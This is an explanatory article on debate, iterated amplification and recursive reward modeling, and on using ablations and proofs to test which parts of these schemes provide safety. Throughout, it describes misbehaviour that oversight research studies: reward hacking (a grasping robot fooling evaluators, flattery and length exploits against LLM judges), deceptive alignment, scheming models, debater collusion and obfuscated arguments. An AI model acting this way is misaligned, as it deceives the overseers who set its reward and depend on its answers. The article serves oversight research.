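# Which part of an alignment scheme makes it safe? Removing components from debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

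## The three schemes and the parts they are made of

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are three schemes for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed all three in 2018. The schemes belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Each combines several parts, such as a pair of models that argue against each other or a procedure that splits a hard question into easy ones. The proposers intended every part to serve a purpose, but a scheme's safety could come entirely from one part. Researchers investigate this with ablations, in which they remove or disable one part of a system and measure what changes.

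### The common problem

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or program gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can compute the reward for a game of Go. A person can judge a simulated robot's backflip by watching two clips and picking the better one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned the backflip from about 900 such choices. But a person can neither perform nor judge some tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

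When an overseer cannot check a model's work, rewarding the model based on the overseer's judgment teaches it to produce work that looks right. In 2017, an OpenAI robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it had grasped it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth more easily. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling extend this remedy to harder tasks by using AI systems to help people evaluate the work.

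This failure is generally called reward hacking, which means that a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is assigned, without doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form, in which the judge that sets the reward is a language model. Training then favors flattery, bragging and misleading claims, because judges tend to overrate them. The problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

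One example can illustrate all three schemes. Suppose a hundred-page report compares two designs for a transit system and concludes that the first is better. A city official with no engineering training has an afternoon to decide whether the conclusion is correct. If the official rewards a model for verdicts that sound well argued, the model will learn to produce such verdicts whether or not they are correct.

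### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, defined a game for two models and a human judge. It has five elements:

1. Both models receive the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, for instance the one who said the most useful true thing.
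5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one model gains, the other loses, and training pushes each to maximize its own chance of winning.

In a debate about the transit report, one debater, Alice, says the conclusion is correct. The other, Bob, says it is wrong because the report understates the running costs of the first design. Alice defends the total, so Bob has to show where it goes wrong. If the total sums a thousand entries, Alice can state a subtotal for each half, Bob can name the half he disputes, and they can repeat the step. After ten halvings one entry remains, and the official needs to look only at that. Irving and colleagues described this procedure for counting prime numbers. For documents too long to read, they proposed that the debaters reveal small pieces to the judge, which works only if a debater cannot forge them.

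A short debate can stand in for a long argument because it narrows to one small point. The full justification of an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large for the official to read, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters always pick their strongest move. A debater who switches to a different line of argument is therefore treated as conceding and loses. Irving and colleagues admitted that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion. In an idealized mathematical version of the game, optimal play lets a limited judge settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone.

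Whether debate favors the truth depends on its proposers' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They considered this an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Where the claim holds, a debater does best by giving a true answer at the start, since an opponent would expose a false one. Debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead give one debater the wrong answer to defend. Consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues before the judge without an opponent, usually assigns the answer too.

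Training uses self-play, with one model playing both roles. This keeps the two sides equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. It also gives each side an opponent that improves at the same pace. Irving and colleagues noted that training might go in cycles, in which both sides become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a version that has gone back to lying. Because human time is scarce, they also suggested training a second model to predict the human judge's verdicts and having it decide most debates. This model could be weaker than the debaters because, they assumed, judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

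### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person who cannot answer a question but can break it into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can identify the smaller pieces that make up a piece of a task, and can do the very small pieces directly.

The system Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) consists of a human H working with several copies of a model X. To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion Q₁, receives an answer A₁, and uses it to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H composes an answer A to Q. In the next step, distillation, X learns to produce A directly from Q, without the subquestions. H then starts again with the improved X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the imitation-based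 version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human answering with access to M.

With the transit report, the official might ask whether the cost totals follow from the tables, whether the forecast of passenger numbers is plausible, and which risks the report leaves out. A separate copy of X takes each question. The passenger question splits further, into present usage, likely growth and capacity at the bottlenecks, and the splitting continues until each question concerns a single page. If every question splits into four, five levels of splitting yield 4⁵ = 1,024 small questions. The official never has to manage them all, because earlier rounds of distillation have taught X to answer the lower-level questions without splitting them, so each new round needs only one level of splitting.

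At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the simplest questions alone, X learns to copy those answers, and H can then use X for slightly harder questions. The gain in each round may be small. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one, X still has something to learn from. To save labor, they trained another model, H′, to imitate how the human chose subquestions and combined the answers, and used it to generate the training data for X.

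Amplification in this form has no separate reward function. The case for its safety is that X is meant to learn its goal from H. Whether a cheaper line that serves fewer districts counts as better, for example, is a value judgment that X is supposed to pick up from the way H weighs the subanswers. After distillation, though, the model has no tree of subquestions and may reach its answers by quite different means. Christiano and colleagues welcomed this flexibility because solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. However, a person who understood and approved every step of the decomposition has not thereby approved the steps that the distilled model takes.

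### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) builds on the method behind the backflip. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, a separate model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the predicted reward. The reward model makes it possible to train the agent over many attempts with a limited amount of feedback. It also separates the objective from the behavior, so people can examine what the agent is learning to pursue without first understanding how it acts.

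The recursion addresses tasks on which the user's own feedback would be unreliable. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge without help. Agent A<sub>k−1</sub> then helps the user evaluate the work of agent A<sub>k</sub>. The helper can provide summaries, background information or the solution to a subproblem that the user has split off.

Suppose A₂ is learning to write transit reports. To reward it properly, the user must know whether a report's conclusion is correct. A₁ can recheck the sums, compare the passenger forecast with past usage, and look for missing costs, each a narrower task than writing the report. The user scores the report using these findings, and the scores train the reward model for A₂. Later, A₂ might help evaluate an agent that plans the transport network of a whole region. Leike and colleagues gave a similar example, in which one agent runs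 experiments and writes a research paper while another reviews whether the experiments were sound and accurately reported.

The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues noted that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. In the transit example, a bare "yes, the conclusion is correct" gives the official no reasoning to check. The assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation as well, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

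They also saw two ways for the recursion to go wrong. First, the list of things to check may be incomplete, and the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, a report scored only on arithmetic and clarity could contain invented passenger numbers. As a partial answer, they suggested that one agent propose the list and another criticize it for omissions. Second, errors may grow along the chain, with small mistakes by A<sub>k−1</sub> causing larger ones in A<sub>k</sub>. They left this problem open. If the errors stay bounded, the argument for safety resembles a proof by induction, with A₁ as the base case.

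### Thirteen parts, and what the schemes share

Side by side, the parts and their intended jobs are these:

| Scheme | Part | Intended job |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Opponent | Finds flaws that the judge would miss and makes false answers costly |
| Debate | Several rounds | Give each side the chance to answer objections, including misleading ones |
| Debate | Narrowing to a small disputed point | Reduces a large argument to something the judge can check |
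| Debate | Self-play training | Keeps the sides evenly matched and turns the prospect of refutation into an incentive for honesty |
| Debate | Judge | Decides the last disputed point correctly and so sets the reward |
| Amplification | Human | Supplies the goal by choosing subquestions and weighing the answers |
| Amplification | Decomposition | Turns a question beyond the human's reach into questions within it |
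| Amplification | Model helpers | Answer more subquestions than the human has time for |
| Amplification | Distillation | Produces a fast model that answers without the subquestions |
| Amplification | Repetition | Extends the range of answerable questions a little in each round |
| Recursive reward modeling | Learned reward model | Spreads limited feedback over many attempts and keeps the objective open to inspection |
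| Recursive reward modeling | AI-assisted evaluation | Lets the user judge work that is too complex to judge alone |
| Recursive reward modeling | Recursion | Uses each trained agent to supervise a more capable one |

All three schemes need a person who judges simple cases accurately. In debate, this person checks the last disputed entry. In amplification, they answer the smallest questions and combine the other answers. In recursive reward modeling, they are the user who turns the assistants' findings into a score. More arguing or further splitting of questions does not help if this person gets the simple cases systematically wrong. Irving and colleagues worried in particular that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

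The schemes also assume that checking is easier than doing, though each relies on its own version of this assumption. Recursive reward modeling requires that evaluating outcomes be easier than producing them. Debate requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. For amplification, Irving and colleagues wrote the assumption as lying is harder than questioning a lie, where a human does the questioning. This version requires more of people, since someone has to think of the right subquestion. In a debate the opponent does that, and may be far better at it than any human.

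The three schemes overlap. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving described debate as a variant of Christiano's approach, and Leike and colleagues called their own scheme an instance of amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. If a developer trains the model that asks the subquestions in amplification to catch the answering model in inconsistencies, that model acts as an opponent, as in debate. A debate critic rewarded for helping the judge instead of for winning is close to the assistant in recursive reward modeling. Removing a part from one scheme can therefore leave something very similar to another.

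### Training a model and helping a judge

All three schemes are training procedures, and the finished model works without most of the apparatus used to train it. A model trained by debate states its answer without debating, and one trained by amplification doesn't need subquestions. The model's safety therefore depends on what training has done to it.

Most experiments, especially on debate, only let existing models argue and measure whether a judge decides more accurately. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, a proposer answers a programming or logic problem, a critic examines the answer, a weaker model judges, and no model learns from the verdict. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, use the verdicts to train the model that writes both the answers and the critiques. This difference matters because reward hacking develops during training. A judge that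 does well on the arguments of a model never trained against it may do badly on that model's arguments after many rounds of reward.

Training on the verdicts of an AI judge is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the debate version of Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. If a fraction r of the votes favors the proposer, the proposer receives r and the critic 1 − r, before penalties for things like excessive length. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check against a known answer. It requires tasks whose answers are known in advance, such as competition mathematics, and those tasks don't need debate. Oversight researchers use RLVR for comparison. They can hide the known answers from the judge, train on its verdicts, and check whether reward and correctness diverge. A separate RLVR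 run then shows roughly how far training could get with a reliable reward.

Full training runs take a lot of compute, so some experiments use best-of-N instead. They sample N outputs from an unchanged model and keep the one that the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training, since an output that fools the judge tends to be selected. But best-of-N can only select from what the model already produces. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand outputs will appear among sixteen samples less than 2 percent of the time, whereas reinforcement learning can make the exploit common after it has been sampled and rewarded.

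## What removing a part can and cannot show

### From brain lesions to machine learning

Ablation began in physiology. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and recorded what the animals could no longer do. Pigeons without a cerebellum could still move but had lost their coordination. Doctors later reasoned the same way about patients whose strokes or injuries had destroyed one region of the brain. Machine learning researchers borrowed the word and the reasoning.

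Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers skip ablations too often. When a paper proposes several changes at once and reports better results, readers assume that every change was necessary, though one of them may have produced the whole improvement. In one case they cited, a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the training settings, and a design hardly modified since 1997 beat the newer ones. But they also warned that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that researchers can learn as much from robustness checks and a close look at the errors.

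No published work appears to set out ablation as a method for studying alignment schemes. Elements of such a method exist separately in game theory, computer security, and a dispute over how to test debate.

### Redundant and complementary parts

Suppose a scheme has two parts, A and B, and testers can measure how often the finished system fails with each part present or absent. The failure rates in this table are invented:

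| | Redundant parts | Complementary parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 20% | 20% |
| A alone | 4% | 20% |
| B alone | 4% | 20% |
| Both parts | 3% | 3% |
| Leave-one-out value of each part | 1 point | 17 points |
| Add-one-in value of each part | 16 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each part | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The leave-one-out value of a part is the rise in the failure rate when testers remove that part from the full scheme. For each of the redundant parts, A and B, it is 4 − 3 = 1 point. A tester who removed A, put it back and then removed B might therefore discard both, which would raise the failure rate by 17 points.

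The add-one-in value is the amount by which adding one part to the bare system lowers the failure rate. For each of the two redundant parts, this is 20 − 4 = 16 points. The two values add up to 32 points, but the parts together lower the failure rate by only 17.

Complementary parts do nothing without each other. For example, a critic might be able to find the one wrong entry in the transit report's accounts, while an official can check an entry but doesn't know which one to check. Each looks worthless when tested alone, but appears to be worth the whole 17 points when removed from the full scheme. In early training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that their critic was useful only in combination with a word limit. Without the limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange, because the judge favored length.

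The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a compromise between the two measures. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) defines it as the average gain from adding an item, taken over every order in which the items could arrive. Two parts can arrive in two orders. If f is the failure rate, the value of A is

½ [(f(neither) − f(A)) + (f(B) − f(A and B))].

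For the redundant parts this gives ½ (16 + 1) = 8.5, and for the complementary parts ½ (0 + 17) = 8.5. Shapley values are attractive because they always add up to the total reduction in the failure rate, but here they are the same for two opposite situations. A developer short of money could drop one redundant part and the failure rate would rise by only 1 point, whereas dropping one complementary part would forfeit the entire benefit. The developer could see this difference in the four failure rates but not in the Shapley values.

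Measuring every combination of parts soon takes a lot of work. A scheme with n parts has 2ⁿ versions, so debate, with five parts, has 32, while a leave-one-out study tests only six. Some of the 32 make no sense, such as self-play without an opponent, but each of the others may need its own training run.

### Parts that fail together

In the redundant example, A alone lets through 4 of the 20 failures, or one in five, and so does B. If their misses were independent, and a failure got through only when both parts missed it, the pair would let through a fifth of a fifth of the failures, or 0.8. The pair actually lets through 3, because B also misses most of the cases that A misses.

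Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to whole alignment techniques. Developers often plan to combine several techniques so that if one fails, another can still work, a strategy called defense in depth. If ten techniques each failed with probability 0.1 and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures were perfectly correlated, that probability would be 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques would add no protection.

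Real safeguards fall somewhere between. For two layers that miss a fraction p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, with correlation ρ between their misses, the fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the redundant example, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.2 and the joint fraction is 3/20, so ρ is about 0.69. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured seven safeguards around a language model and found that estimates based on one safeguard at a time overstated the full stack's safety in every comparison precise enough to tell.

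A small leave-one-out value is hard to interpret because the remaining safeguard may miss the same cases as the one removed. If A and B had missed exactly the same cases, the pair would have failed 4 percent of the time, and removing either would not have changed that rate. If their misses had been independent, removing either would have raised the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points.

Dung and Mai also rated seven techniques against seven general ways of failing. They judged debate vulnerable to five, including collusion between the debaters and tasks on which evaluation is no easier than generation. They judged amplification vulnerable to two, its cost and the risk that training generalizes badly, and only the risk of bad generalization clearly applies to debate as well. If these ratings are right, the two schemes would complement each other well. But the ratings come from reasoning,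 not experiments, and are not always consistent. In their table, Dung and Mai rate amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the accompanying discussion they say that models working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

Their multiplication of failure rates also applies only to techniques that are each meant to suffice alone. The parts of a single scheme mostly depend on each other. In debate, for example, the opponent provides no protection without a judge to persuade, so its failure rate can't be multiplied by the judge's.

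### Choices that decide what an ablation means

The effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway that screens the inputs of AI agents for hidden malicious instructions. Cheap filters handle the clear cases, a small neural classifier classifies the borderline ones, and a default rule blocks whatever remains unresolved. The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway with the classifier switched off. Between 12 and 674 decisions changed, depending on how they defined "off", because deleting the classifier also disturbed the rules for choosing its inputs and handling unresolved cases. When they instead left the classifier in place and replaced its output with a constant, they found that its output could change at most 152 decisions. Even a much stronger classifier in its place hardly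 altered the results. Of the 19 layered defenses they surveyed, 16 came with a test that removed or isolated components, but none came with a test that substituted a constant.

The same choice arises in debate experiments. Without Bob, the official might read only the transit report, the report and a second speech by Alice, or the report and a stock objection, the same for every report, in place of Bob's criticism. Using the stock objection would show whether the content of Bob's criticism matters or whether any objection makes the official more careful.

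An opponent uses computation that might also have helped if used differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems by adding a second, independent consultant, which did not close the gap to debate. Equal computation is harder to define in a training run. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking, so comparing the debate run with the run without a critic after equal numbers of steps does not isolate the critic's effect.

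The effect of removing a part also depends on whether the remaining players can adapt. Suppose Alice has learned to write accurate reports because Bob always attacked the inaccurate ones. If Bob is away for one afternoon, Alice's report will probably be as good as ever, and Bob will seem unnecessary. If he is absent throughout training, Alice can learn that nobody notices understated costs. Kenton and colleagues removed the critic throughout training, by training the same starting model again without one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing rebuttals from debates between existing models produced no measurable change in the judge's performance. It notes that rebuttals might still be valuable in training, which the setup could not detect. The same caution applies to the finding by Gould and colleagues (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, that optimizing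 the critic adds little, because Gould and colleagues used best-of-N as a proxy for training.

The last choice is what to measure. Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, and proposer accuracy is the share of correct answers. These two measures and the reward can move in different directions. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the reward rose while the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less and the proposer's answers got worse. Someone who recorded only the reward would have concluded that the critic was a hindrance. Judge accuracy can also mislead, because a judge who approves every answer will be right 95 percent of the time if the proposer is right that often.

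The rate of the worst dishonesty may matter more for safety than any average, but it is the hardest to measure. If a part prevents one disastrous answer per ten thousand questions, a test of a thousand questions without that part would produce no disastrous answers about nine times out of ten, and the part would then seem to do nothing.

### Consultancy as the baseline for debate

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant is assigned an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Replacing debate with consultancy therefore changes two things at once. The judge loses the opponent's criticism and, half the time, hears only the argument for the wrong answer. In a debate with assigned answers, one model also defends the wrong answer, but the judge always hears the argument for the right one too.

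A made-up example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a judge decides correctly 90 percent of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the truth, and 40 percent of the time after hearing one argue for a falsehood. In ordinary consultancy, where the consultant argues for each equally often, the judge is right 65 percent of the time. If debate yields 80 percent, adding an opponent seems to raise accuracy by 15 points. But if the consultant chooses its own answer and chooses correctly nine times out of ten, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 percent, 5 points higher than with debate.

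Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use this second version as the baseline. In open consultancy, the model picks a side and writes a justification. Its reward is a trusted non-expert's estimate of how likely that side is to be correct. After training, the overseer adopts whichever side the model picks.

Open consultancy lets an untrusted model choose which side to argue. According to Roger, training for persuasiveness leaves even a scheming model little choice. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best one for the falsehood, the model gets a higher reward by choosing the truth, whatever its own aims. If the falsehood is more convincing, open consultancy gives the wrong answer, but ordinary consultancy cannot do better than chance in that case either.

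Open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose true arguments convince the judge slightly more on average, but individual arguments vary widely in ways the model cannot predict. When a debate sets one true argument against one false argument, the false one wins almost half the time. In open consultancy, a model trained on its average reward learns to choose the true side every time. The model can also work through a long calculation before choosing an answer, whereas a debater with an assigned answer risks reaching its opponent's conclusion. Roger admitted that the noise example relies on somewhat unrealistic assumptions, including that an argument is as convincing alone as beside its rival.

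Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments, disputed that last assumption. Someone can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either on its own. A judge who sees both has to choose between them, and each side can point out the other's mistake. On this view, debate works because the judge compares the arguments, and consultancy doesn't guarantee that the truth will be the more convincing side. Roger agreed that interaction between arguments will often matter, especially with very capable models, but considered when and for which tasks it matters to be an empirical question.

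In the discussion under Roger's post, another experimenter defended the random assignment. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a judge can reach 90 percent by deferring to it, so it is hard to see what any form of oversight adds. Differences are easier to detect when the judge starts from even odds. The experimenter added that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the reward also shapes which answer the model gives. Roger partly accepted both points, saying that assigned consultancy helps people trying to get debate to work, but that people who want to know how best to use an untrusted expert need the stronger baseline.

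Later studies kept the name "consultancy" but did not train the consultant to be as convincing as possible. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Confirmation bias* about their own work and an earlier study, in both of which the consultant chooses an answer. In the discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger objected that a test without this training cannot show whether honesty would remain the best strategy after it. Even so, Recchia and colleagues reported that untrained consultancy is already hard to beat reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses it as the main baseline. The proposer in that study defends its own answer with or without a critic, so the comparison comes close to removing only the critic.

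Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, objected to both baselines and to judge accuracy as a measure. They imagined a procedure, OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would beat many serious schemes on accuracy while providing no oversight.

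They proposed to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it. In a separate run the model argues for the false answer, and p₂ is the probability that the judge then gives that one. The agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₂.

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities can sum to more than 1 because they come from separate runs, as when a judge accepts both arguments about √3. Under OpenTrust, both equal 1, so the score is zero. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same exchange in either case, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the score becomes a form of judge accuracy.

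The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a variant of the score that cannot exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, and the judge without any help 1.24. Debate therefore scored at least a full point higher than consultancy but less than 0.2 higher than the unaided judge. Most of its apparent advantage over consultancy came from consultancy scoring far below the unaided judge.

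A single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23, far above consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that conversation makes this judge easier to manipulate. That may be so, but the questions were not the only difference. The consultants also had different instructions, which told them that convincing the judge was their sole goal.

### Failures that present models do not show

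A part of an alignment scheme may guard against a failure that models do not yet show. Removing it would then change nothing, just as removing a building's sprinklers changes nothing on a day without a fire. One danger on Dung and Mai's list is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its overseers' goals until it can safely act on its own. If no model in an experiment does this, every safeguard against it will have a leave-one-out value of zero. This is the main objection to judging parts by ablation, and it is correct for rare or future failures.

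Researchers can partly test whether a scheme is safe by provoking the failure it is meant to prevent. Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to be misaligned and then trained it. Accuracy rose with and without a critic, and peaked higher with debate. This shows that the training could override an instruction to misbehave. It is weaker evidence about a model whose bad aims come from its earlier training and which has reason to hide them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledged that their measure has a similar limit, because it depends on current models being able to act out dishonesty reasonably well when told to. They also found that more capable debaters gained more from telling the truth, but they did not treat this trend as a guarantee for models beyond human ability.

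Even a good simulation would miss some failures. Roger noted that both debate and open consultancy fail if a model can cause a catastrophe with a few actions, since training corrects bad behavior only after it has occurred. They also fail if a model avoids trying good arguments during training, because training can reinforce only what the model has tried.

But the objection goes too far if people use it to dismiss every negative result, because someone could claim that any component guards against some future danger. Extra parts also cost money and can cause new failures, as the long-winded critic did. Someone who wants to keep a part that no experiment can show to be useful therefore needs to name the failure, explain how the part prevents it, and state the conditions under which that explanation holds.

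*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument of this type. It relies on a debate protocol that works only if small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation do not greatly change its result. Where this condition fails, the protocol returns no answer, which makes the scheme less useful but not dishonest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that its preference for debate over relying on how models generalize is "currently due to our belief about debate's theoretical properties". A mathematician can do a similar kind of removal on paper by dropping one assumption from a proof and working out whether the conclusion still follows.

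## Proofs with an assumption removed

### One advocate or two

The original proposal for debate, by Irving and colleagues, includes a theorem that replaces the human judge with an error-free computer program. The program runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best available move. Under these assumptions, the number of speeches determines which yes-or-no questions the judge can settle.

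With one advocate, the judge can settle the questions in NP, which are those where every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. One example is whether ten trains can serve all forty stations every hour. Finding a timetable that does this may take very long, but the judge can quickly check one that Alice presents.

"Is this the best possible timetable?" is harder, because the answer depends on all the other timetables. An opponent makes it manageable. Alice names a timetable x, and Bob tries to name a better one, y. The right answer is "yes" if there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with Alice. Logicians write "there is" as ∃ and "for every" as ∀. If q is the question and H is the judge's program, further speeches extend the pattern:

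| Speeches | Condition for "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| Alice only | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Every question in PSPACE corresponds to an alternating condition like the one in the last row, and in a debate between two perfect debaters, Alice chooses at each ∃ and Bob at each ∀. Removing the opponent therefore reduces the questions the scheme can answer from PSPACE to NP, and fixing the number of rounds leaves them somewhere between the two. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE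 is far larger than NP but have not proved it. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

The classical theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted advocate can also lead a polynomial-time judge to the right answer on any PSPACE question, provided that the judge asks random questions. In theory, then, a developer could remove Bob and the judge could still decide the same questions. But the method requires the judge's whole procedure to be written as explicit mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for a human judge, someone would essentially have to "read the code" behind the person's judgment. The theoretical case for an opponent therefore depends on the judge being a black box, meaning that others can request its verdicts but cannot analyze how it reaches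 them.

### Eight numbers

Suppose the transit report lists the yearly running costs of eight lines, in millions: 12, 7, 9, 15, 8, 11, 6 and 14. The total is 82, but Alice claims 79. The official has time to look up one entry. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice splits her total into 43 for the first four lines and 36 for the last four. Bob disputes the 36.
2. Alice splits 36 into 19 and 17. Bob disputes the 17.
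3. Alice splits 17 into 6 and 11. Bob disputes the 11.
4. The official looks up the eighth line, finds 14, and rules against Alice.

Alice would still have lost if she had split her total differently. If a total is false and two subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is false, so Bob always has a false half to dispute. The official only has to check three small additions and one entry. If Alice had told the truth throughout, every path would have ended at a correct entry and Bob would have lost.

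Without Bob, the official must pick the halves at random and reaches the false entry with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The chance would be higher if Alice spread her error over several entries, but she has no reason to do that. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes this situation for a person who questions a single model. If a conference schedule violates one of its J requirements, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with probability 1/J.

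Checking more entries makes the official more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose a list has a hundred entries, one of them false. The official must check 95 entries for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the official wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct entries, an accurate list passes 95 checks only 38 percent of the time (0.99⁹⁵). A critic who directs the official to one entry therefore also protects honest proposers, because the official has only one chance to make such a mistake.

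If we keep Bob but remove the narrowing, he can only say that the total is 82. Alice has stated only a total, so Bob has no claim about a particular line to dispute. The official has to add up all eight numbers to find out who is right.

Now suppose that both parts are in place but the official misreads the eighth entry as 11. Alice wins with her false total. If she had told the truth, Bob could have won by steering the debate to the same entry and disputing the 14. The verdict is wrong in both cases, even though the critic and the narrowing work as intended.

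*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob gives the number of one wrong step. If there are s steps, Bob's number takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads that number, the result of the step and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps.

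They also proved that if the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read 20 bits in practice, however hard the problem is, but their formula gives a higher number for long computations. Either way, the judge reads very little, and most of it is Bob's pointer to the mistake.

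### When the critic cannot find the flaw

Bob could find the false half each time because he could add up the numbers himself. The PSPACE theorem ensures that he can do this by assuming he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people. They fixed several problems in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

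*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) spells out an example with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors in half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob runs the test and knows that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which half to dispute. He would have to guess right at almost every one of a thousand or more halvings.

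A critic who cannot locate the flaw does no better than the random check that caught Alice one time in eight. Giving both debaters equal computing power does not solve this, because Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. The judge also cannot reject every argument that Bob cannot verify, since an honest Alice might use the same argument about a number that really is prime. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they thought the problem might also limit amplification, which splits questions in a similar way.

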